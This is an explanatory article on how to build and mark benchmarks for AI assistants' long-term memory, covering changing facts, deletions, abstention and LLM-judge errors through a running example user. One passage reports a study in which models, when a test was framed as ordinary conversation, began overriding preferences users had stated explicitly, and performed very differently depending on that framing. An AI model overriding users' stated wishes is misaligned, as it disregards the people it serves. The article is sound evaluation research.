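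The plan also makes it easier to write the questions. To write a question about an updated fact, a model looks for one point in the plan that states the fact and another that changes it. Each point links to the messages generated from it, which provide the evidence. A human reviewer discards bad questions and keeps two for each of ten abilities, which gives 20 per conversation and 2,000 overall. Seven abilities come from earlier sets. The other three are putting events in order, noticing contradictions, and following an instruction given long before. If Maya asks in March for all recipes to use grams, a question in June can test whether the assistant still does so.

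Many published BEAM results don't use the benchmark's long conversations, so a score means little unless the conversation length is reported with it. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026), for example, uses only the shortest tier, which has 400 questions on 20 conversations of about 100,000 tokens each.

Newer sets tend to test more specific abilities. *EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) covers five invented people and divides each person's life into five areas, such as work and family. Each person has 20 conversations and 30 questions, some of which require facts from more than one area. Such a question for Maya might be "Which of the restaurants my new colleagues suggested should I avoid?", which combines her job with her allergy.

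The narrow focus leaves only 30 cross-area questions in the whole set. Acuña's own memory system scored 0.653 on them, against 0.629 for a model that read the full history, a difference of less than one correct answer.

### Writing the facts before the text

Spencer says that test builders usually generate conversations first and then extract the answers from them. An extractor can misread a conversation, and an outside audit found errors in LoCoMo's answer key. Spencer's description fits LoCoMo better than it fits LongMemEval or BEAM, where researchers decide on some of the facts before any chat exists. But even in those sets, much of the history is text that nobody planned in detail. For example, a borrowed chat in a LongMemEval history could include a stranger's remark about eating peanut butter for breakfast that conflicts with a fact about the user, although Wu and colleagues tried to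 avoid such conflicts.

Spencer's method goes further and starts with a complete script. A program generates a list of facts about a fictional user, with the dates between which each is true, how long facts of that kind usually last, and where the fact will appear. For Maya, part of the script might look like this:

| Fact | True from | True until | Kind | Appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to peanuts | Childhood | No end date | Permanent | Chat, 12 January |
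| Lives in Leeds | 2023 | 15 May | Slow to change | Chat, 2 February |
| Has a cold | 3 March | 10 March | Short-lived | Email she sends, 4 March |
| Lives in Porto | 16 May | No end date | Slow to change | Email from her brother, 20 May |

A language model then writes the chats and emails from a list of the facts that each one has to contain. A program creates the questions by filling in templates from the script, never from the finished text. Because the script includes dates, Spencer could ask about six of the users after three, six and nine weeks. The complete set has 383 questions of 15 types.

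Even when the script is correct, the writing model can leave out a planted fact, which makes a question about that fact unfair. A verifier therefore checks that every planted fact appears in the text. If one is missing, the model rewrites the passage, and after several failures the passage goes into the set with a warning.

Spencer also ran an answerability audit. A language model received a user's complete history, with no memory system involved, and tried to answer every question. A memory system shouldn't lose marks on a question that the model can't answer even with all of that history. The model answered 215 of the 220 questions correctly, and Spencer removed the other five.

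The only evidence for those five was in messages from other people, such as a relative's email, and the model did not treat it as established. Maya's move to Porto would raise the same problem if the only evidence were her brother's email. An evaluator who wants assistants to be careful about who said what could keep such a question and also accept the answer "Her brother wrote that she moved."

These checks catch missing facts better than facts the writing model has added, because the verifier only checks that the planted facts are present. Suppose the model gives Maya a peanut butter sandwich in session 20 to make a chat livelier. The history would pass the verifier because her allergy is still in the text. The audit might also miss the contradiction, because a model that reads the whole history could still answer "peanuts" when asked about her allergy. The audit did expose one case of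 invented content, but Spencer leaves a systematic search for such additions to future work. Until then, evaluators who use this method should read at least a sample of the histories.

### Choosing the material

The six sets differ enormously in size and shape.

| Set | Histories | Length of each | Questions per history |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 15 | 10 days | About 13, in two languages |
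| LoCoMo (released set) | 10 | About 16,600 tokens | About 199 |
| LongMemEval | 500 | About 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens | 1 |
| BEAM | 100 | 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 20 |
| EngramaBench | 5 | 20 conversations | 30 |
| Spencer's set | 20 | Up to 9 weeks, at most about 5,200 tokens | 18 to 20 |

A history can be long in the time it covers or in the amount of text it contains. Spencer's histories cover up to nine weeks but would fit on about ten printed pages, while the shorter LongMemEval histories run to a few hundred pages and often cover less time. Histories that cover more time are better for testing whether a system handles change, and those with more text are better for testing whether it can find one fact among many pages. Maya's evaluator probably needs both kinds.

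Real conversations would be the most convincing material, but the evaluator doesn't know what is true of the people in them, can't publish them without exposing private information, and can't move a fact from session 3 to session 30 to test whether its position matters. Simulated conversations avoid all three problems, but generated users are tidier than real ones, as Spencer acknowledges. Human raters gave BEAM's conversations 4.57 out of 5 for realism, although a text can seem realistic without resembling what users typically write.

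The length of the sessions in a test may affect its results. *Beyond Memory Construction* reports that a LongMemEval session averages about 2,100 tokens, whereas requests to language models in actual use average 5,400. The comparison is loose, since a request normally includes all the earlier messages in the chat and may have nothing to do with a personal assistant. Still, when the researchers joined several LongMemEval sessions into one, the memory system Mem0 saved fewer records and answered fewer questions correctly. An evaluator who uses only short sessions could easily miss this problem.

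To test finished products, Wu and colleagues had annotators type three to six sessions into ChatGPT or Coze for each of 97 questions, then clear the memory and start again. They had to skip some of the questions about time, because the products date a message when it arrives and the team couldn't spend months on the test. An evaluator who can't set the dates may have to run the test in real time or leave out such questions.

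Facts also differ in how openly the user reveals them. "I'm allergic to peanuts, please remember that" is a fair test of storage and retrieval because the user's wording can't be blamed for a failure. But most people don't talk to an assistant like that, so a test made up of such statements will probably overestimate how much the system remembers. LongMemEval's incidental facts are closer to ordinary use, and annotators can still check that they are there because the user states them. Facts that the user only implies, such as where Maya lives when she has mentioned only a job in Porto, test inference as well as memory. They belong in a separate category because a wrong answer might mean that the system forgot the job, or that it remembered the job but didn't infer where she lives.

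Invented names keep the model from answering from general knowledge. If Maya works for a real company that has offices only in Porto, a model could name the city without remembering anything she said about it. This can inflate scores considerably. Spencer cites the MemGym set, on which leading models scored 70–85% on a diagnostic test from prior knowledge when the names were real. A smaller problem with invented names is that a search may find an unusual word more easily than "Porto" or "Leeds". Spencer's fictional material is probably the better default, with some ordinary names mixed in to make the search harder.

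The history can also be shorter or longer than the model's context window. If the whole history fits, a good score doesn't show whether the memory system contributed anything, and the evaluator would need control runs to find out. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) argues that in this case a model can pass LongMemEval or BEAM with no memory system. "Pass" is too strong, since no model in Tavakoli and colleagues' tests averaged more than 0.29 out of 1 on BEAM at lengths that fitted in its window, though newer models would presumably do better.

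When a history is too long for the context window, the system has to select which parts to use. On BEAM's questions about specific details, Llama 4 Maverick, which accepts a million tokens, scored 0.49 when it read million-token conversations directly. It could read only the most recent part of the 10-million-token conversations, and it scored 0.08 on those. With a simple search over the conversation, it scored 0.43 at one million tokens and 0.38 at 10 million. Each conversation has only two such questions, so the figures are rough, but the drop from 0.49 to 0.08 is too large to ignore. Very long histories are also expensive to run and hard for people to check, and few users may ever produce that much text. A shorter history is reasonable if it matches how people will use the assistant, as long as the evaluator doesn't credit the memory system for answers the model could find by reading the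 history in its context window.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether to publish the questions. Public sets let different teams compare their results and let outsiders find mistakes, as they did in LoCoMo's answer key. But developers can also tune their systems to a public set, and the questions may end up in a model's training data. *Beyond Memory Construction* trained the part of its system that divides conversations into topics partly on LongMemEval's session boundaries, and LongMemEval is also one of its two main test sets. The October paper that tested on LoCoMo, by contrast, kept all of LoCoMo's conversations and questions out of its training.

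Spencer's approach makes a compromise fairly easy. The evaluator can publish the program that generates the scripts, along with one set of questions for development, then generate new users for the final test and keep them private. Spencer had a related problem because the best-performing memory design in the short-history test came out of earlier failures on the same users. The six users with longer histories came after the design was fixed, so their results are better evidence of how it would do with someone new.

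## Testing facts that change, lapse or were never stated

A test in which no fact changes can give full marks to a memory system that saves only the first thing a user says on each subject. That system would still give Leeds as Maya's home on 29 June, when that answer is out of date.

Many tests barely measure this weakness. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) counted the updates and deletions before each question in several test sets. They found none in LoCoMo and at most two per question in LongMemEval.

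When facts change, a memory that isn't updated can be worse than no memory. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent that only added records scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

### What the assistant should do

The right response depends on how the fact went out of date. The examples below add some details to Maya's history.

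| Case | What Maya has said | Her question in June | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | She lives in Leeds; later, she has moved to Porto | Where do I live? | Porto |
| Change implied by an event | She loves recipes that take all evening; later, her new job keeps her at the office until nine | What should I cook tonight? | Something quick, or ask how much time she has |
| Dependent fact, new value known | If she gets the Porto job, she'll call her mother on Saturdays instead of Sundays; later, she gets it | Which day do I call Mum? | Saturday |
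| Dependent fact, new value unknown | Her bus ride to work takes 20 minutes; later, she changes job and city | How long is my commute? | Unknown since the move |
| Request to forget | Her weight; later, she asks the assistant to forget it | How much do I weigh? | She asked to have that removed (without giving the figure) |
| Never stated | Nothing about a dog | What is my dog's name? | She has never mentioned a dog |

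After an explicit correction, the old fact is still the right answer to some questions. If Maya asks where she lived in March, the answer is Leeds. Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, therefore argue that a system should keep the old record but mark it as superseded. They wrote 800 questions about ten profiles, some about the current value and some about an earlier one. When they added such marks to the graph-based store Graphiti/Zep and used them in both the search and the reader's prompt, accuracy rose from 48% to 72%. If a user instead asks the assistant to forget a fact, it shouldn't give the old value even when the question is about the past.

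Some facts lapse without a replacement. Maya might ask about marathon training every day for two weeks in April and never mention it again. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 preference histories drawn from real users' online activity and found that the interest faded in 13% of them. When an interest fades, the assistant should give it less weight. A short burst of interest is harder to interpret, since it could be a passing curiosity or the start of a lasting hobby. Unless later sessions show which it was, the answer key should accept either reading.

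### Explicit updates

Even when a system finds an explicit update, it can fail to use it. Hu and colleagues built a stripped-down version of this test, FactConsolidation, as part of their benchmark MemoryAgentBench. They paired true facts about the world with later, rewritten versions that contradict them, joined these pairs into texts of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, and told the systems to trust the later statement. Some questions can be answered directly from one fact, while others require combining several, such as where a certain person's spouse died.

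In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Turowski (2026) used the direct questions to study what happens after retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered them using evidence that a keyword search retrieved from the 6,000-token text. When the search returned 512 tokens instead of 64, accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the results always included the newest statement. Most errors came on questions where the results also included an obsolete version.

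Turowski then gave the reader model exactly four statements, including the correct one, and replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete version. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 44.6%, and from 100% to 87.8% with the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where the swap made a correct answer wrong, the model gave the old value. Checking only whether the search had found the right statement would not have revealed these errors.

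FactConsolidation probably makes updates look harder than they are for facts about a user. Its obsolete statements are true, so the model may have learned them in training, whereas no model has learned in training that Maya lives in Leeds. But models also sometimes answer with old values in *When Context Changes* (2026), which used 180 ledgers of changing records and asked explicitly for the state after all updates. Moving a mention of the old value closer to the question raised the share of old-value answers by 6 to 7 percentage points, even though the text marked that value as obsolete. To test for this, the evaluator could have Maya reminisce about her Leeds flat on 28 June, then ask the next day where she lives.

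### Penalising outdated facts in a longer answer

A longer answer can contain both the new fact and the old one. If Maya asks for a weekend plan, the assistant might suggest a walk in Porto followed by lunch in Leeds. A marker who only checks that Porto appears would give the plan full credit.

Uddin and colleagues designed their benchmark, Memora, to catch such answers. It has ten simulated users, with histories covering a week, a month or a quarter. Roughly a third of the operations on stored facts are updates or deletions. Each question comes with two checklists, one of current facts that the answer should contain and one of outdated facts that it should leave out. The score is

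$$\mathrm{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{MPA} - \lambda(1-\mathrm{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}.$$

MPA is the share of items on the first checklist that the answer satisfies, and FAA is the same share for the second checklist. $N_{\text{presence}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the numbers of items on the first and second checklists. The penalty therefore equals the number of outdated facts in the answer divided by the total number of items on both checklists.

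Suppose Maya's weekend plan has to reflect three current facts and avoid one outdated one. A plan that gets all four right scores 1. A plan that includes the three current facts but also uses the outdated one, sending her to Leeds, still scores 0.75, even though she can't follow it.

For a question with one item on each list, such as where she lives, naming both cities scores 0.5. Answering only "Leeds" would give −0.5, which the formula raises to 0. Declining to answer also scores 0, so the measure doesn't distinguish it from a wrong answer.

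The penalty for outdated facts was still large enough to change a ranking. On the month-long histories, the memory systems MemoryOS and A-Mem scored 112.8 and 112.0 out of 300 before the penalty, ahead of Nemori with 105.4. Nemori lost 15.4 points to the penalty, while the other two lost more than 28 each, so Nemori finished first of the three.

A small penalty doesn't always mean that a system handles change well. Language models that read as much of the history as fitted in their context windows lost 32.6 points on average with a week of history but only 17.8 with a quarter. Uddin and colleagues explain that the longer histories did not fit, so the models did not see much of the outdated or the current material. For systems with a separate memory, the average loss grew from 18.2 to 29.5 points as old records accumulated. These systems all used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, and a current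 model might well do better with the same records.

### Changes that the user only implies

If Maya says that she gets home after nine, a model may have to infer that she has stopped wanting elaborate recipes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of inference with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. Each user has six months of conversation, averaging about 163,000 tokens. A life event changes some of the user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preferences, though later conversations may reflect them. The model picks the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits the old preference.

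The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, so a model that falls back on a generally sensible reply will tend to do worse than chance. The type of error is more informative, because for every model more than a quarter of the wrong answers fit the old preference, whereas an even spread would give a quarter.

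Li and colleagues also checked whether the models had missed the relevant conversations. They gave two of the newest models only those conversations, and accuracy did not improve. Accuracy rose by 11 to 22 points when they added one sentence stating the change, so the models had been failing to infer the change from the conversations.

To set the rate of change in their simulation, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned experience might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of the experiences were followed by a large shift, defined as a move of at least three points on a seven-point scale in two to five of the preferences. Many of these experiences were probably smaller than a move to another country, but an assistant that discarded an old preference after every piece of news would still usually be wrong. A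 fair test therefore also needs events that leave the user's preferences unchanged.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) summarises a study that compared stated and implied changes more directly, using nine models and 27,720 items. The models were nearly perfect when the user stated the new preference. When only an event implied it, they were right 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, whereas people answering the same questions were right 93.3% of the time. On the strictly unambiguous items, people scored 90.0% and the models 2.2%, so vague questions are unlikely to explain the gap.

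When the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, accuracy rose by 52 points, but the models began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. An AI model wrote Barlark's article, which says little about the test items, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If the effect holds, an evaluator could change the results greatly by changing the framing. It makes sense to use the framing of the actual product and to report both how often the assistant misses an implied change and how often it overrides a preference that still holds.

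### Dependent facts and requests to forget

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests facts that depend on other facts. The researchers mapped which facts depend on which in two settings, personal life and a software project. They used the resulting networks to generate 100 episodes of about 35,000 tokens each, with 694 questions to ask after a fact changes.

In the Cascade task, the user gives a rule, such as which medicine to switch to if a diagnosis changes. The diagnosis then changes, and the system has to work out the new medicine. In the Absence task, the user says that one fact depends on another, with a remark such as "if I move, this would change", but gives no rule for finding the new value. After the change, the right answer is that the old value is uncertain, as with Maya's commute. The Deletion task checks whether the system stops reporting a fact the user has asked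 it to remove.

A system that never stored Maya's weight would pass a deletion test by accident. Jung and colleagues therefore ask the question both before and after the change and give credit only if both answers are right. They apply the same rule to Cascade and Absence. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) uses their data but bases its scores on the answers after the change, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

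In the default configuration, the six memory systems averaged 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence. All six used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to manage the memory and to answer. The last two columns below compare two models for managing the notes in a simple system that keeps them in one text file. These results come from 20 episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers for both.

| Task | Average of six systems | Text file, GPT-4.1 mini | Text file, Claude Opus 4.7 |
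|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall of one fact | 62% | 95% | 60% |
| Combining several facts | 23% | 65% | 80% |
| Listing all past values | 35% | 70% | 20% |
| Deletion | 17% | 20% | 80% |
| Cascade | 2.9% | 0% | 32% |
| Absence | 1.4% | 7% | 59% |

When Opus 4.7 saved a fact, it also noted what the fact depended on. When a change arrived, it used these notes to find and rewrite the affected facts straight away, so the reader didn't have to work out the consequences later. This cost about 70 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini. It also made the system worse at exact recall and at listing past values, as the table shows.

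The memory systems are only partly responsible for the very low averages. GPT-4.1 mini did little better when it read the whole transcript, scoring 3% on Cascade and 4% on Absence. The standard prompt also asked five of the six systems for "the value only", which doesn't encourage the answering model to say that the value is uncertain. When Jung and colleagues told the model to find the rule, check whether anything had changed and then answer, a system with a simple search by meaning reached 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence. That prompt provides most of the solution, but the results show that the model could often do the reasoning when told to.

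### When to decline

When used on every question, the same prompt cut exact recall in that search system from 95% to 55%. Some of the drop may come from the strict marking, which requires the user's exact words, but a reader that looks for reasons to reject a fact will probably also reject some that are still true, and abstention involves the same trade-off.

Suppose an evaluator asks two systems 100 questions about Maya. Her history contains the answers to only 80 of them. One system always answers, and the other often declines.

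| | Always answers | Often declines |
|---|---|---|
| 80 answerable questions: right | 72 | 54 |
| 80 answerable questions: wrong | 8 | 2 |
| 80 answerable questions: declined | 0 | 24 |
| 20 unanswerable questions: invented answer | 20 | 2 |
| 20 unanswerable questions: declined | 0 | 18 |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 72% |

The overall scores are identical, but the systems would be very different to use. The first gets 90% of the answerable questions right and none of the unanswerable ones. The second gets 67.5% and 90%. If $u$ is the share of unanswerable questions, overall accuracy is

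$$\text{accuracy} = (1-u)\,a + u\,d,$$

where $a$ is accuracy on answerable questions and $d$ is the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines. The tie exists only because $u$ is 0.2. With LongMemEval's 6% of unanswerable questions, the first system would win by about 85% to 69%. With half the questions unanswerable, it would lose by 45% to 79%. A test builder can therefore decide the winner by choosing the mix, perhaps without noticing. Reporting $a$ and $d$ separately avoids this, and readers can then apply whatever mix they expect in practice.

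Which system is better also depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth 1, declining 0, and a wrong answer $-c$. A system that is right with probability $p$ gains on average by answering if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%. In the example, the first system scores $72 - 28c$ and the second, more cautious system scores $54 - 4c$, so the second is better once $c$ exceeds 0.75. $c$ may well be below 0.75 for a forgotten film title, but it is far higher when Maya asks whether she has ever mentioned a cashew allergy.

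A good way to measure both rates is to ask the same question about two versions of a history. For example, the evaluator can ask for the name of Maya's dog, first with a history in which she mentions her dog Biscuit, then with a copy that has every mention of the dog removed. The system has to answer "Biscuit" for the first and decline for the second, so a system that always declines or always guesses will fail one of the two.

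The evaluator should also check the reason a system gives for declining to answer. "I don't know" would pass for the dog's name, Maya's weight and her commute, but she never mentioned the dog's name, she withdrew what she said about her weight, and her commute has probably changed. If the assistant says she never mentioned her commute, it has lost the fact. If it says the ride took 20 minutes in Leeds and asks how she gets to work in Porto, it has kept the fact and noticed the change.

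## Marking the answers

After a memory system answers the questions, the evaluator compares each answer with the answer key. Ten systems tested on LoCoMo's usual 1,540 questions produce 15,400 answers, so a program or a language model normally marks them. Either can make enough mistakes to change the result, and the key can contain mistakes too.

### Exact match, token F1 and LLM judges

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 if it isn't. The marking program usually ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision, $P$, is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The score combines the two:

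$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An LLM judge is a language model that marks the system's answer right or wrong, given the question and the reference answer.

Suppose Maya asks which snack the assistant suggested for her flight. The reference answer is "roasted chickpeas", and the assistant replies, "Chickpeas! I suggested roasted ones for your flight." The reply has eight words, including both words of the reference answer, so $P$ is 0.25, $R$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.40. The table compares this reply with a dangerous one.

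| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickpeas! I suggested roasted ones for your flight. | 0 | 0.40 | Right |
| Roasted peanuts. | 0 | 0.50 | Wrong |

Exact match gives both answers zero, and token F1 ranks the wrong one higher because it is so short.

Exact match still works when the question specifies the form of the answer. If Maya asks how many cookbooks she has bought this year and adds "answer with a number only", a program can mark the reply reliably. Most questions about a user leave the wording of the answer more open, so Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for LongMemEval.

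The judge's instructions determine which answers count as correct, and Wu and colleagues wrote separate instructions for several question types. The judge must reject an answer that gives only part of the required information, but accept a count of days, weeks or months that is off by one. If Maya mentioned her new job six weeks ago, the judge should accept "seven weeks". An answer about an updated fact may also mention the old value, as long as it gives the new one as the answer. Memora, which takes marks off for outdated facts, could score the same reply lower.

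### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, people mark a sample of the same answers, and the evaluator counts how often the judge agrees with them. Wu and colleagues did this with two models' answers to 30 questions of each of LongMemEval's seven types. The judge agreed with human experts on 410 of the 420 answers, or 97.6%. Agreement was lowest, at 27 out of 30, for one model's answers to preference questions and the other's answers to abstention questions. With only 30 answers in each group, the true agreement rate for either group could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

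Raw agreement can make a poor judge look good. If 90% of a system's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the people each say "right". The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1.

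*EvalMem* (2026), which is mainly about where errors arise in a memory system, checked its judge, GPT-5 mini, against human annotators. The researchers drew 120 answers at random from seven systems' results on three test sets. Two annotators marked each answer without knowing which system had produced it or what the judge had decided, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the final human mark on 96.7% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.91.

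The four disagreements were all borderline cases. Some answers gave the right value along with irrelevant, outdated details, which would be like telling Maya that she lives in Porto and takes the 20-minute bus to work. Others hedged before guessing at something the history doesn't contain, such as "I'm not sure you've told me your dog's name, but I think it's Biscuit." The rest described the right period in different words, such as "the week before 25 May" for "18 to 24 May". An evaluator can settle such cases in advance by writing a rule for each. *EvalMem*, for example, requires the answer to an unanswerable question to clearly refuse or acknowledge that the evidence is insufficient.

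Checking a judge against a second model is weaker than checking it against people, because two models can be lenient in the same way. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for conversations that include images. Its judge, a Qwen model, agreed with GPT-5.4 mini on 96.4% of 800 answers but with people on only 93.6% of 484 (the samples overlapped but were not identical). In 29 of its 31 disagreements with people, the judge had accepted a wrong answer. Several of the models tested were also Qwen models, so the researchers checked whether the judge favoured them. It was 3.0 points more lenient than GPT-5.4 mini on Qwen models' answers and 2.7 points more lenient on the others, so it showed hardly any favouritism.

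A small human check can miss a judge's weaknesses. In *Mnemis*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked the judge's marking of 60 of their system's LoCoMo answers, half of which the judge had accepted, and found no mistakes. But even with no mistakes among those 30 accepted answers, about 10% of all the answers the judge accepted could be wrong. Their system also scored above 90%, so it produced few wrong answers on which to test the judge.

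### The LoCoMo audit

In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs checked both the answer key and the judge. It published the audit in its Substack newsletter, with a list of the errors and scripts for repeating the work.

A review of the 1,540 reference answers found that 99 (6.4%) were wrong. Some include facts that don't appear in the conversations. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the speaker says only "this beauty", and the photo's caption reads "a red sports car". The name of the car appears only in the search terms for the stock photo, and no memory system receives those terms. In another case, someone says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives Sunday's date, so a system that works out the correct date is marked wrong. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

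The audit found sound reference answers for only 1,441 questions, so a perfect system marked strictly against this key would score about 93.6%. Tang and colleagues reported 93.9% for theirs, or 1,446 questions, so at least five of the answers marked correct must be to questions with a faulty key. In each of those cases, either the system made the same mistake as the key or the judge overlooked a mismatch. The next-best system in their main comparison scored 92.3%, about 25 questions behind, which is not a secure lead when 99 questions are faulty.

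These errors also affect newer work. LoCoMo-Plus, a later test set, has a better-validated method for judging its new questions, but Penfield Labs points out that it also reuses all 1,540 original questions unchanged.

To test the judge, Penfield Labs generated deliberately wrong but on-topic answers to all 1,540 questions. GPT-4o mini marked them with the settings and prompts used in published evaluations, and accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. Most of the wrong answers it accepted were vague, identifying the topic but leaving out every detail.

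In Maya's case, such an answer might be "I suggested something light that would be easy to carry." It shares no word with "roasted chickpeas", so even token F1 would give it zero. Penfield Labs notes that a memory system with weak retrieval tends to find the right conversation but miss the detail. If a lenient judge marks the resulting answers correct, the test misses the fault it is meant to detect.

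### Other evidence on the key and the judges

*LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of errors in the answer key. Three experts checked the reference answers to 314 LoCoMo questions against the conversations and found that 19 (6.1%) were wrong. These questions are among the 1,540 that Penfield Labs audited, so this is a second check of part of the same material.

Their results for the judge were almost the opposite. They used LoCoMo's official marking prompt with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the experts reviewed all 3,768 of its decisions on answers from 12 methods. The judge had rejected 293 right answers and accepted only one wrong answer. Their figures imply that it accepted about 88% of right answers. Correcting the mistakes raised the methods' scores by 4 to 11 percentage points and changed some of the rankings. On LongMemEval, the same judge rejected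 18 right answers and accepted 16 wrong ones in 1,300 decisions.

Errors in the answer key may have caused some of the 293 rejections. A correct answer will normally fail if it contradicts an incorrect reference answer, and the 19 faulty questions account for 228 of the marking decisions.

Penfield Labs used an older, smaller model as the judge and wrote answers designed to fool it, while Yu and colleagues used a newer model and answers that memory systems had given. Either difference could explain much of the gap between their results. An evaluator who uses GPT-4o mini with LoCoMo's usual prompts has good reason to worry that it will accept vague wrong answers, but the 63% acceptance rate should not be generalized to all LLM judges.

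Ren and colleagues checked their judge on a much larger scale by re-marking answers with fixed rules. Seven of their nine kinds of question have answers that a program can check, such as a number, a date, a yes or no, or a refusal. They applied the rules to 12,234 answers from 34 models and memory systems. Of all these answers, 5.4% were wrong by the rules but accepted by the judge, and 1.0% were right by the rules but rejected by the judge. The judge therefore accepted about 9% of the wrong answers and about 97% of the right ones.

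The judge was most lenient on questions about the order of events, where it often gave credit for nearly correct sequences, and least lenient on sums and counts. Average accuracy was 42.3% with the judge and 37.8% with the rules, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.78. The top five systems stayed the same under the rules, but three of the top ten dropped out. All three had given long justifications that the judge accepted and the rules rejected. Some of those rejections may be too strict, since a rule can miss a right answer inside a long explanation.

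### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, simple arithmetic can correct the score. Let $p$ be the true accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accepted right answers make up $ps$ of the total and the accepted wrong ones $(1-p)f$, so the observed accuracy is

$$A = ps + (1-p)f.$$

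Suppose a system is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 97% of right answers. If the system's wrong answers contain specific errors, an $f$ of 0.11 is reasonable, based on the audit. If they are vague, $f$ could be 0.63. The observed scores are then

$$0.60 \times 0.97 + 0.40 \times 0.11 \approx 0.63, \qquad 0.60 \times 0.97 + 0.40 \times 0.63 \approx 0.83.$$

The two systems have the same true accuracy, but their scores are 20 points apart. A more accurate system that is right 70% of the time and makes specific errors would score only 71%, below the vague system's 83%.

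Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$p = \frac{A - f}{s - f}.$$

With $A = 0.834$, $s = 0.97$ and $f = 0.63$, this returns 0.60.

If two systems have the same $s$ and $f$, the gap between their observed scores is the true gap multiplied by $s-f$. With the lenient judge, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 3.4. A judge that is equally lenient towards both systems makes the gap smaller but doesn't reverse it. Penfield Labs therefore goes too far in saying that score differences below 63% can't be interpreted when a judge accepts 63% of wrong answers. Leniency is a serious problem when the judge accepts one system's mistakes more readily than the other's.

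The correction fails if $s$ equals $f$, because the judge's decision then contains no information about whether an answer is right. If $s$ and $f$ are close, small errors in measuring them cause large errors in the estimated accuracy. In the example, an evaluator who measured $f$ as 0.58 instead of 0.63 would estimate the true accuracy as 65% instead of 60%.

The formula also fails if the evaluator measures $f$ on the wrong kind of answer. A judge that accepted 63% of every system's wrong answers would score a system that was never right at about 63%. Yet Tang and colleagues list LoCoMo scores of 51.3% for the memory system LangMem and 58.5% for Zep, which the formula would turn into negative accuracies. Different judges may have produced some of these scores, but an $f$ of 0.63 is almost certainly too high for the mix of mistakes real systems make. An impossible result like this is a sign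 that the error rates don't fit the answers.

The formula also doesn't correct for errors in the answer key if the people who measure $s$ and $f$ assume the key is correct. They have to check answers against the history instead. Ideally, they should also measure the rates separately for each system and question type, because a judge that marks counting questions reliably may accept wrong answers about the order of events.

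### A marking procedure

The evaluator should check the answer key before running any system. Two people can answer each question from the marked evidence without seeing the reference answer, then compare their answers with it. They should also confirm that the text the system will receive contains the necessary information and that the key names the right speaker. A program should recalculate the dates. After the run, any question on which several unrelated systems gave the same "wrong" answer is worth rechecking, since the key may be wrong.

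The next step is to give the judge wrong answers and count how many it accepts. For the snack question, the evaluator could submit "roasted peanuts" as a specific error and "something light" as a vague one. The wrong answers should also include old values for questions about updated facts and hedged guesses for unanswerable questions. The set should include right answers in unusual words too, to check whether the judge is too strict. If vague answers pass, the evaluator can revise the judge's prompt to require the specific detail, then test the new prompt on fresh examples.

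Once the judge performs well enough, the evaluator should use the same exact version, settings and prompt for every system. The different results for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest that naming the prompt alone isn't enough. Keeping all the answers also helps, because if the provider retires the judge model, the evaluator can re-mark them with a new judge instead of comparing scores from two different judges.

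Finally, people should mark a sample of each system's real answers, with access to the history but without seeing the system's name or the judge's decision. The evaluator should sample accepted and rejected answers separately, because a random sample from a strong system contains few rejections. If people confirm a share $a$ of the accepted answers and find that a share $b$ of the rejected ones were right after all, the estimated true accuracy is

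$$p = A\,a + (1-A)\,b.$$

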